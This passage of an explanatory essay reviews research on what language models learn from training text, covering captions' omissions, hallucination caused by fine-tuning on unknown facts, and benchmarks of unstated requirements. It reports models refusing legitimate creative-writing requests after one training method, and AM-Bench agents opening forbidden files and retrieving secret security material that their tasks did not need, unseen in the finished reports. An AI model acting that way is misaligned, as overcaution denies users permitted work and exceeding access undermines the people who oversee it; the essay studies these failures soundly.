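GPT-3 and PaLM are now several generations old, so their scores don't describe current models, but they do show that, at least for colours, a bigger model doesn't just copy the bias of its text more faithfully. Models were less successful with events in *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023), which tested five models, from BERT to the much newer MPT, on 1,215 pairs of sentences. The models almost always gave a higher probability to a possible event than to an impossible one, such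 as a laptop buying a teacher. They were less reliable, though still better than chance, at preferring likely events to unlikely ones, such as a boy tutoring his nanny. Reporting bias may be part of the reason, since people write eagerly about unlikely events but hardly ever about impossible ones.

### What captions leave out

The strongest evidence against relying on scale comes from models that handle images. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) looked at four things that people seldom put in captions. People seldom say where objects are relative to each other, because "a cat left of a dog" makes the reader wonder why the side matters. They seldom count objects, because "a group of cats" is easier to write than "six cats". They also seldom mention what is absent, or what came before or will come after, such as that a thrown ball will fall.

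The researchers searched several sets of training captions for words like "under", "three", "not" and "before". They checked samples by hand to remove false matches, such as "under" in "jeans under $25". In LAION, a collection of about two billion captions from the web, they estimated that only one caption in a thousand used their chosen words to describe position.

They tested models on tasks that people find trivial, such as choosing between "before" and "after" captions for a photograph. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, learns from LAION by matching images to captions. The table shows its smallest version's score on each task and the best score among four larger versions.

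| What captions omit | Share of LAION captions that include it (%) | Smallest OpenCLIP (%) | Best of four bigger versions (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1 | 30.6 | 28.4 | 25.0 |
| Absence | 0.1 | 11.5 | 13.2 | 25.0 |
| Before and after | 0.2 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| Number | 1.7 | 43.4 | 64.1 | 11.1 |

The models scored worse than guessing on absent properties because they ignored the word "not". When they had to choose the true caption about a property an object lacks, they tended to pick one that names a property it has.

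Kamath and colleagues then compared 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in size, number of captions and length of training. Models trained with more computing power were no better at handling position or before and after, and only very slightly better at handling absence. They were clearly better at counting, but would have needed several orders of magnitude more computing power to match people. Captions also illustrated counting more often than the other skills, although the counting test used pictures from LAION, which may have raised the models' scores.

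Captions in other languages didn't supply the missing information. A small OpenCLIP model trained with translations of foreign captions did worse on three of the four tasks and slightly better on the fourth, absence. Kamath and colleagues infer that speakers of all languages leave these things out. That is plausible, but one small model is weak evidence.

Models that produce text about images did better. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 61.7% on position, compared with 37.6% for the 7-billion version, though it gained little or nothing on the other tasks. OpenAI's o1 reached 97.6% on position and 97.0% on before and after, but only 64.7% on absence. Qwen2-VL scored 98.3% on position with 7 billion parameters, so a model doesn't need to be very large to tell left from right. The developers of o1 and similar systems haven't published their training data, so outsiders can't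 tell how much of the success came from scale and how much from examples chosen to teach these skills. All of these systems date from 2024 or earlier, and their scores may not reflect how well current systems do.

### Asking for what is missing

If people leave these things out of captions because nobody wants to read them, they should include them when asked. Kamath and colleagues paid people to caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing datasets. The instructions for LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo ask for positions and numbers, while those for COCO don't. The researchers wrote the fourth set to ask for all four kinds of information. The table shows how many of the 100 captions written under each set contained each kind.

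| What the caption mentions | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's instructions | PixMo's instructions | The researchers' own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Number | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Absence | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Before and after | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

People supplied little beyond what the instructions named. One comparison is exaggerated, because COCO's instructions tell people not to describe what might have happened in the past or future. Requiring longer captions didn't have the same effect as naming what to include. When the researchers added a 50-word minimum to COCO's instructions, the shares of captions that mentioned position or number roughly doubled, but none of the 50 captions mentioned absence or time.

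How much such captions would improve a model is less certain. The researchers couldn't afford to collect a full training set, so they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 examples, of which 39% involved counting, the same share as in their captions. The model then counted correctly 54.4% of the time, compared with 50.7% after training on an equal number of ordinary examples. The gain is modest, and the experiment didn't test the new captions, because the added counting examples came from an existing set of questions and answers.

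Kamath and colleagues write that their results prove scale alone can't solve the problem, but in their limitations section they call scaling laws a hypothesis that could fail at much larger scales. The trend they measured is also specific to OpenCLIP, and its training method may partly explain the result. They point out that a model that only has to match a picture to the right caption can usually do so from the most obvious objects, without the rest of the sentence. A language model, by contrast, has to predict every word, including "left" and "six".

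### General and local knowledge

The colour results and the caption results are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. The usual colour of a banana is the same in every text that involves bananas, so a model can infer it from thousands of indirect clues. The number of cats varies from one photograph to the next, so a model has to get it from the photograph itself. Unlike the model cloned from the pharmacist, which never receives the allergy record, OpenCLIP had the information it needed in its input, but its training captions seldom required it to count.

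Kamath and colleagues give a related explanation for why colours are easier. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so what a model learns from one carries over to the other. But a picture taken before a football match has little in common with one taken before an exam.

Background knowledge can be general or local. General knowledge, such as the fact that penicillin can kill an allergic patient or the age at which children start nursery, holds across many cases, and many writers have had some reason to touch on it, if only in passing. Local knowledge concerns one patient, firm or piece of software. Training on vast amounts of text has given models a good deal of general knowledge, including some that nobody states directly. It can't give them local facts that never appeared in the training text.

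In the pharmacy example, reading alone can't tell a model whether a particular customer is allergic to penicillin. The model could read every paper on the drug and learn exactly how common the allergy is, how dangerous a reaction would be, and which customers are at greater risk. But unless something about the customer indicates whether they are allergic, the model's best estimate of the chance will still be one in ten. Without asking, the best it can do is give everyone drug B, which costs more than four times as much as asking.

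Companies and their software are full of facts that no public text records. Suppose the programmers at a small firm never rename a certain database column because a customer's billing program reads it every night. They learned this when somebody renamed the column and the billing program failed. A model trained on all public code may have learned that old databases often have unlisted users. But it can't have learned about this customer, and nothing in the firm's code explains why the column keeps its odd name.

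A few local facts do reach the training text, because some patients are famous and some firms publish their code. But these facts go out of date. Gordon and Van Durme mention that many statements on the web still named George Bush as president after he had left office, and the number of such statements gives a model no sign that they are no longer true.

General knowledge can still help with local facts by showing a model what to look for. A model that has learned the general connection between fever and travel has a reason to ask about a local fact such as the customer's trip to Ghana. But the pharmacist knew that the baker hadn't been away, so her transcripts show her selling him paracetamol without asking any questions. Fine-tuning a model with broad general knowledge on these transcripts will reward it for doing the same.

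## Does copying well-informed answers teach a chat model to invent facts?

Suppose a company pays a pharmacist to write sample replies for a chat model to copy, and one customer asks whether he can drink grapefruit juice while taking a rarely used epilepsy drug. She knows the answer, so she replies confidently. If the model already learned this fact in earlier training, the example teaches it to use what it has learned. If it didn't, the example may teach it to answer such questions confidently whether or not it knows anything about the drug.

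### Schulman's hypothesis

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk at Berkeley that copying well-informed answers can teach a model to answer without knowing. As The Decoder reports it, he pictured a language model as containing a web of connected facts from its training text, and fine-tuning as teaching it a way to turn those facts into answers. If a fine-tuning example names the Han Solo spin-off film, *Solo*, but the model hasn't already learned that title, it learns to answer without knowing. The answer in the example is already correct, so the people who write the examples can't prevent this by being accurate and would have to know what the model knows.

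Schulman thought bad training answers could also cause the opposite error, teaching a model to withhold what it knows. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restates the argument at greater length and gives a clearer example. Developers often train a small public model to copy the answers of a larger commercial one. If the larger model declines a question that the small one could have answered, the small one learns to decline it too. Inventing facts and withholding known ones are the two errors in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, applied to answers instead of questions.

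Goldberg also points out that a model might memorise the answer to the question about Han Solo, which would do no harm. It learns to invent facts only if it generalises from such examples, and whether it does needs to be tested.

A reader commenting on Goldberg's essay objected that OpenAI had already published evidence against the idea. Its InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, found that the model fine-tuned on human answers hallucinated less than both the original model and the one trained further by reinforcement learning. But the paper counted hallucinations in tasks such as summarising, where the facts are in the text the user supplies, while Schulman's argument is about questions a model must answer from memory.

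### Finding out what a model knows

Testing the hypothesis requires sorting training answers into those the model already knows and those it doesn't. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this by questioning Google's PaLM 2-S before they fine-tuned it. Their questions came from a public database of facts, such as where a town is or who founded a company. They asked each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers drawn at random, for a total of 170 answers per question.

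They called a fact highly known if the most probable answer was right with all ten sets, maybe known if it was right with only some of them, and weakly known if only randomly drawn answers were ever right. They called a fact unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which happened for 36% of the questions. The unknown label seems to have been mostly accurate, since none of the fine-tuned models in their comparison of these categories later got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

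Long answers are harder to sort because they mix many facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split each training answer into single claims and used another model to write five questions about each claim. The model they were about to train answered every question twice. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. By this test, about 79% of the factual claims in a public dataset of volunteer-written answers counted as known for Qwen 3 4B, a small model from Alibaba.

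These methods measure what a model can produce when asked, which may be less than it has stored. Whether a fact counts as known also depends partly on the chosen threshold.

### What unknown facts do to known ones

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on training sets of equal size, varying the share of facts the model didn't already know from none to all. They then tested it on different questions. In some runs they stopped training when the score on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after five to ten passes through the data. In others they continued for 50 passes, by which time the model had memorised the whole training set. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four training sets that each contained only one kind of fact.

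| Training facts | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, early stop | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 passes through unknown facts, the model correctly answered barely more than half of the questions it had answered reliably before. Training time matters so much because the model learned unknown facts far more slowly than known ones. At the early stopping point, it had learned only a few of the unknown facts, and removing the unknown facts from the mixed training sets made almost no difference to the score.

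A linear formula fitted the results of all the mixed runs well. For every tenth of the training set that consisted of unknown facts the model had learned, its accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points, while the same share of known facts raised it by about 0.7. Unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that the training set didn't contain, but by less than half as much. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without grounds.

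That reading is reasonable, but the experiment measured something slightly different from what Schulman predicted. He expected a model to invent answers where it knows nothing, while Gekhman and colleagues mainly showed that a model gets questions wrong that it used to answer correctly.

### What a model says when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues came closer to the original claim in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). They reasoned that a model can't use what it knows to predict the right answer to an unfamiliar training question, but it can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually get. This is like the average that the cloned pharmacist settles on, except that the model lacks knowledge rather than the information on the screen. By this reasoning, the model should fall back on the same average when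 it later meets an unfamiliar question.

One experiment tested this on Llama 2 7B with a multiple-choice exam. In one training set, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the answers to unfamiliar ones were always B or C. On familiar test questions, the model favoured the right letter. The less familiar the question, the closer its predictions came to half B and half C. A second model was trained with all four letters equally common for both familiar and unfamiliar questions, and its predictions moved towards an even spread over the four letters as the test questions became less familiar.

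The more telling test used trivia questions with short written answers. Kang and colleagues trained one model on the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. For a second model, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and it gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned without regard to which questions were familiar. It answered "I don't know" about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. The three models started out identical and were trained on the same questions, so the difference must come from how the training answers matched the model's existing knowledge. This is the best evidence for Schulman's hypothesis, at least for a small model and short answers.

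### Guessing or forgetting?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) confirmed the loss of known facts but disputed the reason for it. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, they repeated the earlier experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, using a training set of 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. In the smallest model, accuracy on other highly known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. When they trained on known facts only, accuracy stayed near its peak.

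Kaplan and colleagues argued that the subject of the new facts shouldn't matter if the cause is a habit of answering regardless of knowledge, but should matter a great deal if new facts overwrite old ones stored nearby. To test this, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names blended from real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes for names. The model learned both kinds completely. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after it learned a million blended names, but never by more than about 4 points with the codes. Partly scrambled names had an effect in between. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference, in which learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model towards putting Milan there.

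This is strong evidence about why models forget, but weaker evidence against Schulman, because Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get the question right. Their experiment doesn't show whether the model became more likely to attempt questions it could never answer correctly. A model might also learn to answer freely about random codes without doing the same for cities, since the two look nothing alike.

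The two explanations may overlap. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that fine-tuning on little-known facts lowered accuracy by 5 to 10%, even when the model had seen all of those facts in pretraining. They proved that such training can lead a model to ignore the name in a question and give a generic, plausible answer, even though it has stored the right one. In that case, a habit of guessing would itself make the model give wrong answers about facts it knows. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in contexts where they don't belong.

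Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of the forgetting without changing the training answers. They added a penalty for moving away from the predictions the model made early in fine-tuning, which reduced forgetting from about 15 points to 2 while the model still learned the new facts. With 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, the penalty reduced it from 7.4 points to 1.7. However, a model that retains all its knowledge can still make things up about facts it never learned.

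### Errors that fine-tuning didn't put there

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a rival explanation with two parts. The first is that some errors follow from the statistics of pretraining. A stranger's birthday can't be inferred from the rest of the text, so a model that hasn't memorised it can only spread its probability across the days of the year. If the model then names a date, it will nearly always be wrong, even though it has learned everything it could from the text. The second is that developers judge their models with tests that reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score.

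Models can invent facts before anyone fine-tunes them. When Gekhman and colleagues asked PaLM 2-S where Benedict was, before any fine-tuning, its answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. The correct answer was Hubbard County. The worked examples in the prompt presumably made it more likely to name a place, but no fine-tuning had done so.

To separate the explanations, one can change a single stage of training and leave the rest alone. Kang and colleagues showed that the choice of fine-tuning answers matters when a model gives short answers, and Becker and colleagues showed the same for long ones, so pretraining statistics can't explain everything. Becker and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B three times on the same prompts, varying only which factual claims they left in the answers. Each training set included 302 examples in which the model should decline to answer. They then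 asked for biographies of 500 people, and for descriptions of 500 other subjects from fields such as computing and geography, about half of which have no Wikipedia page.

| Factual claims in training that the model knew | Biographies declined | Biography claims supported (%) | Descriptions declined | Description claims supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 214 | 51.8 | 97 | 84.7 |
| Half | 13 | 39.5 | 45 | 78.7 |
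| None | 4 | 39.1 | 22 | 79.0 |

The model declined to write 214 biographies when its training answers contained only claims it knew, and four when they contained only claims it didn't know, although both training sets included the same number of refusals. Refusal examples apparently teach a model little about its limits if the other examples show it answering beyond them. Oddly, the results were nearly the same whether half or none of the claims were known, although one would expect errors to rise steadily with the share of unknown claims. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because the answers averaged 16.5 claims in the all-known set and 12.6 in the all-unknown set.

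The first row also counts against Schulman's hypothesis as a complete explanation. Even when the training answers contained only claims the model knew, nearly half of what it wrote in its biographies was unsupported. Some of that may come from mistakes in identifying which claims it knew, but pretraining probably accounts for much of the rest.

Kang and colleagues also tested the effect of scoring in reinforcement learning experiments. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When declining also lost 3 points, the model guessed more as questions became less familiar. When declining lost no points, it declined more. With no penalty for declining, an answer is worth giving only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right. So the scoring rule can also produce guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue, and changing the rule can reduce guessing even with the same questions.

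None of these experiments varied the pretraining text, the fine-tuning answers and the scoring rule in the same model, so they can't show how much each contributes.

### Matching the answers to the model

Schulman's remedy was to include examples of doubt in the fine-tuning data, so that the model learns how to express it, and then to use reinforcement learning to teach the model when to express it. He thought copying alone couldn't teach a model when to express doubt. Kang's second trivia model suggests that it can, if someone first finds out what the model knows.

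Gekhman and colleagues tried the same substitution on a training set in which half the facts were unknown. With early stopping, the ordinary model answered every test question, getting 43% right and 57% wrong. The model trained to say "I don't know" answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, so it got about 36% of all the questions right and 22% wrong, and declined 41%. Most users would surely prefer this model, but it would score lower on a test that counts only right answers. Its accuracy on the questions it answered also held up after 50 passes through the training data, when the ordinary model's had dropped to 38.8%.

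For long answers, one can remove the unknown claims and keep the rest. Becker and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on the same 3,468 prompts. The table gives their counts of supported claims, along with rounded estimates of the unsupported claims calculated from their percentages.

| Training answers for Qwen 3 4B | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Descriptions declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
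|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As people wrote them | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 2 | 8,059 | 2,500 |
| The model's own, unchecked | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 6 | 7,882 | 2,900 |
| The model's own, checked against Wikipedia | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 1 | 7,842 | 1,900 |
| People's, without claims the model gave a low probability | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 0 | 8,111 | 1,900 |
| People's, without claims it couldn't recall when questioned | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 55 | 6,157 | 1,200 |

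Training the model on its own unchecked answers didn't help, presumably because those answers already contain inventions. The last method, which Becker and colleagues call Recall Rewrite, produced the most reliable text but also lost accurate information. It removed nearly three unsupported claims for every supported one it lost in the biographies, but in the descriptions it lost more supported claims than it removed unsupported ones. The simpler filter, which drops claims to which the model gives a low probability, reduced unsupported claims by about a third in the biographies and a quarter in the descriptions and lost almost no information. Becker and colleagues favour Recall Rewrite for its accuracy, but the simpler filter seems better for many uses.

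Recall Rewrite also made the model refuse requests it should have answered. On a benchmark that mixes sensible questions with questions about invented words, it refused 66% of the invented-word questions, up from 44% after ordinary training, but the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 79% to 71%. On a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 requests, mostly for creative writing that didn't require factual accuracy.

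In Gekhman and colleagues' results, the best training examples for PaLM 2-S were facts it got right only some of the time. Training on them improved its answers to similar questions, with no real loss of accuracy on those it already answered reliably. Training a model only on facts it always gets right would leave out these useful examples.

The right training answers also differ from model to model. An "I don't know" that suits Qwen 3 4B would teach a larger model to decline questions it could answer correctly, which is the error Goldberg described. Developers must therefore question each new model separately, and Becker and colleagues consider their method too costly to use on all of a developer's data. The method also teaches the model only to decline. A customer who asks about grapefruit juice is safer with "I don't know" than with an invented answer, but he still needs the correct one.

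### How much of present-day hallucination this explains

Fine-tuning on facts a model doesn't know does teach it to invent facts in the models researchers have tested, but this is one of several causes of false answers. Schulman himself distinguished wrong guesses from other failures, such as accepting a false premise in a question or continuing from an earlier mistake. The last of these has no obvious connection with fine-tuning on unknown facts.

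According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took these findings into account when it fine-tuned Llama 3, so that the examples agreed with what the model had learned in pretraining. Current assistants also go through further training after they have copied sample answers. Becker and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B, whose developers publish a copy of the model after each training stage. After fine-tuning on sample answers, the model declined to write 9 of the 500 biographies, and 31% of its claims were supported. After training on preferences between pairs of answers, it declined 200, and 46% of its claims were supported. After reinforcement learning, it declined 229, and 52% were supported. On the other descriptions, however, the share of supported claims rose only from 77.9% to 78.5%.

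Becker and colleagues' three-way comparison gives a rough estimate of the effect in one model. When the training answers contained only claims the model knew, instead of only claims it didn't know, the number of unsupported claims fell from about 5,700 to 2,500 in the biographies, largely because the model declined to write so many of them. In the descriptions, it fell from about 1,200 to 1,000. Ordinary human answers are much closer to the all-known extreme, so a developer who started from them would have less to gain. The estimate also comes from a four-billion-parameter model that had to work from memory. A larger model knows more of what its training answers contain, which should weaken the effect, but outsiders could check this only if its developers published those answers.

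## Do current systems respect requirements that nobody states?

An assistant can get every fact in its answer right and still give bad advice if it misses a requirement the user didn't mention. Suppose a father wants an antibiotic for his six-year-old, and an online pharmacy's model recommends tetracycline. The model may never have learned that the drug stains children's teeth. It may have learned this, and would explain it if asked, but failed to use it here. Or the father may not have mentioned a child, in which case only a follow-up question could have revealed the patient's age.

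All three failures produce the same confident recommendation, but more medical text could help only the model that lacks the fact. To find out which failure occurred, one can ask the model about the fact directly and check whether the missing information was in the conversation or available through the model's tools.

### The car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media asking whether someone who wants to wash his car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres from his home. He should drive, because the car has to be there, but all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up by Opper AI in which five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials.

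The other 48 models probably knew that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, but didn't apply that fact. To find out why, Li and colleagues tested seven open models with between 4 billion and about 120 billion parameters, whose probabilities they could read directly. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same with questions about going out for coffee, where the right answer does depend on distance. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, its answer about the car wash should not change with distance.

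Distance made a large difference in all seven models. As it grew, the preference for walking faded in much the same way for the car wash and the coffee shop, with correlations between the two patterns of 0.80 to 0.97. The car wash only lowered that preference by a roughly constant amount. Qwen3-32B, for example, favoured walking by about 4,400 to 1 for a coffee shop 10 metres away and still by about 130 to 1 for a car wash at the same distance. It didn't switch to driving to the car wash until the distance reached 2 kilometres.

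Six of the seven models preferred walking at 100 metres, whichever wording of the question the researchers used. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving, but its preference also changed with distance. It favoured walking to the nearest coffee shop by only about 2.5 to 1, so a small shift towards driving was enough to produce the right answer about the car wash. Li and colleagues conclude that the unstated requirement influences a model's answer but does not determine it.

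Li and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the question. Changes to the distance moved every model towards driving. Changes to the goal, which is the only reason to drive, usually had a smaller effect, and not always in the same direction. The size of these effects depended heavily on the replacement words, so the researchers relied more on the distance test.

That test has limits too. The researchers read the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" immediately after the question, so the models had no chance to reason first. The coffee questions also don't mention a car, and that word may push a model towards "drive" by simple association. If so, even the modest shift overstates how far the models used the requirement.

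### When driving is the wrong answer

A model may also say "drive" because driving is usually the safe answer to such questions. To test for this, Li and colleagues wrote pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes the requirement. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the item light enough to carry. The edit should change a model's answer if the model uses the requirement, but not if it always picks the safe answer.

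In July 2026, they tested ten models on 100 such pairs, seven times each, with the models' usual reasoning settings. The table shows how often each model chose the action that meets the requirement, such as driving. The last column covers only the 16 pairs that resemble the car wash, where something has to be at the destination.

| Model | When the requirement applied (%) | When it didn't apply (%) | When it applied, pairs like the car wash (%) |
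|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96 | 12 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 100 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99 | 19 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 23 | 69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90 | 25 | 60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87 | 24 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 28 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 | – |

Every model applied a requirement that wasn't there more often than it missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on every question where the requirement applied but wrong on nearly a fifth of the others. A test made up only of the first kind would not have included any of the questions it got wrong.

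The best models have largely stopped making the original mistake. On question pairs like the car wash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors when the requirement applied, but GPT-5.4 was wrong more than half the time. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the ten models correctly chose driving only 46% of the time on average. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have done better on the car wash because the question was already famous. Developers have released stronger models since July, so these scores may understate how well the newest systems do.

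The human scores are probably too high. Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of five raters agreed on the answer to each version, which removed questions that people found confusing, and then used those same ratings as the human score. The same 22 people took part in all three rounds of checking, so some rated revised versions of questions they had already seen. Raters could answer "both", "depends" or "neither", while the models had to choose. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored very slightly higher than the raters on the researchers' combined measure, but a fresh group of people would be a fairer comparison.

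Li and colleagues tested four models with three instructions to think about what the task requires, and only one of the twelve combinations brought a reliable improvement, of about four percentage points. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions made it apply requirements that were absent about five points more often. Stating the requirement outright did help the models that had been missing it. For example, Llama 4 Scout chose correctly 16 points more often when the question mentioned that the couch was too heavy to carry than when it mentioned the colour of the cover. We would expect this of a model that can use a fact but doesn't supply it unprompted.

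### Requirements an agent has to look for

The car-wash question contains everything needed to answer it, but an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, often has to find out more before it acts. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models as agents in 205 simulated scenarios based on iPhone functions. They work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company that could gain business if developers decided their models needed more human-made data.

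In one scenario, a user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, each wearing one of her AirPods. Connecting the AirPods is easy, but the agent also has to switch the phone to mono so that each earbud plays the full sound. It then has to notice that the balance is set far to the right and centre it, or one listener will hear very little. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent has to start it again. GPT-5 did all of this in a run that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter print in full. Of the runs from 11 models, 89% turned on mono but only 11% also centred the balance.

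To pass a scenario, an agent had to meet every criterion. GPT-5.2-pro did best overall, passing 48.3% of the scenarios and meeting an average of 72.7% of the criteria per scenario. The weakest model, Gemma 3n E4B, passed 4.9% of the scenarios.

Many agents failed because they didn't check the phone's state, although their instructions said they couldn't see it and would have to use actions to discover it. In another scenario, a user wants captions during a lecture, and most agents turned them on in the phone's settings. But the sound was playing through an Apple TV in the lecture room, and the Apple TV has its own caption settings. Gemini 3 Flash discovered this with one check and turned on the right captions.

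A few scenarios seem to test whether the model has the relevant fact at all. In one, a phone is set to Swahili in Kenya, live captions aren't available in Swahili, and the agent is expected to choose British English captions without changing the phone's language. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter accept that an agent may not easily discover this kind of fact.

The pass rate is low partly because of how the test was built. A language model drafted each scenario and revised it until the model attempting it failed. The final set kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Every scenario can therefore be solved, but 48.3% is not an estimate of how often an agent would handle an ordinary request correctly.

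Language models also ran the test, with Claude Opus 4.5 simulating the phone and GPT-5.2 judging the results. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter say that identical actions led to identical results, citing a consistency of 98.6%, but their appendix shows that this figure measures only whether the same type of action changed the same settings. Identical actions produced exactly the same result 93.3% of the time. That is fairly good, but an agent could still fail because the simulated phone misbehaved.

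### Finished work that breaks the rules

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 48 tasks, such as scheduling meetings, repairing software and writing reports. Each task has one version with full instructions and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints are unclear or missing. The context includes which files and tools to use, and the constraints are mostly bans on opening certain material. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A harness is the program that passes a model its instructions and carries out its actions.

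Huang and colleagues scored completion and compliance separately. They always judged compliance by the rules in the full version, even when the agent had never received them.

| Version of the task | Completed (%) | Complied (%) | Both (%) | Asked the user a question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal unclear | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 |
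| Context unclear | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Constraints unclear | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 |

Making the constraints unclear or removing them reduced completion by an average of 2.1 percentage points and compliance by 73.0. When the goal or context was unclear or missing instead, agents finished far less often but mostly followed the rules, which were still in their instructions.

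A user may never notice that an agent finished a task by opening files it should have left alone, though he would soon notice one that couldn't finish because it had no goal. In one task, agents had to produce a report from a website's access logs. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced twelve byte-for-byte identical reports across two harnesses and two versions of the instructions. By Huang and colleagues' scoring, it broke the access rules in five of those runs. In one of the five, it retrieved internal metadata and secret security material that the report didn't need. A supervisor who checked only the reports would have approved all twelve. He would have needed the log of the agent's actions to see which runs had broken the rules.

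This may also explain why the agents asked so few questions about constraints. A missing prohibition doesn't get in the way of the work as a missing goal does. Agents asked the user something in about one in twenty runs with a missing prohibition, compared with nearly a third of runs with a missing goal.

### Could anyone have known?

It is fair to blame an agent for breaking an unstated rule only if a sensible person in its place would have guessed the rule, or at least asked. In AM-Bench, it is often doubtful that a person would have done either. One task is to find three times for a meeting with a customer. The full instructions ban the agent from opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the descriptions of the relevant tools include warnings that these contain private account details and credentials and aren't needed. The version with missing constraints removes the ban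 and the warnings, and adds an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". A human assistant given that version would open the packet, which Huang and colleagues' scoring counts as a violation.

Huang and colleagues' instructions for writing these versions allow such invitations but don't require them, so we can't tell from this example how many tasks include one. But the results suggest that the problem is widespread, since none of the 2,880 runs with missing constraints both finished the task and complied. Because every model failed every time, the tasks themselves most likely led them to fail. Huang and colleagues don't report how people would do on these tasks.

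The versions with unclear constraints are a better test, because part of the original ban remains. In the meeting task, the agent must still not retrieve "clearly credential-bearing or secret material", although the tool descriptions now present the forbidden packet as part of the final submission. A tool's name can also hint that it is off limits. One forbidden tool in a task about file permissions has "shadow audit packet" in its name, and a Linux administrator might remember that the "shadow" file holds the system's encrypted passwords. Compliance fell by 52 points when the constraint was unclear and by 94 when it was missing. The 52-point drop is better evidence of the agents' judgment, and the average of 73 combines both drops.

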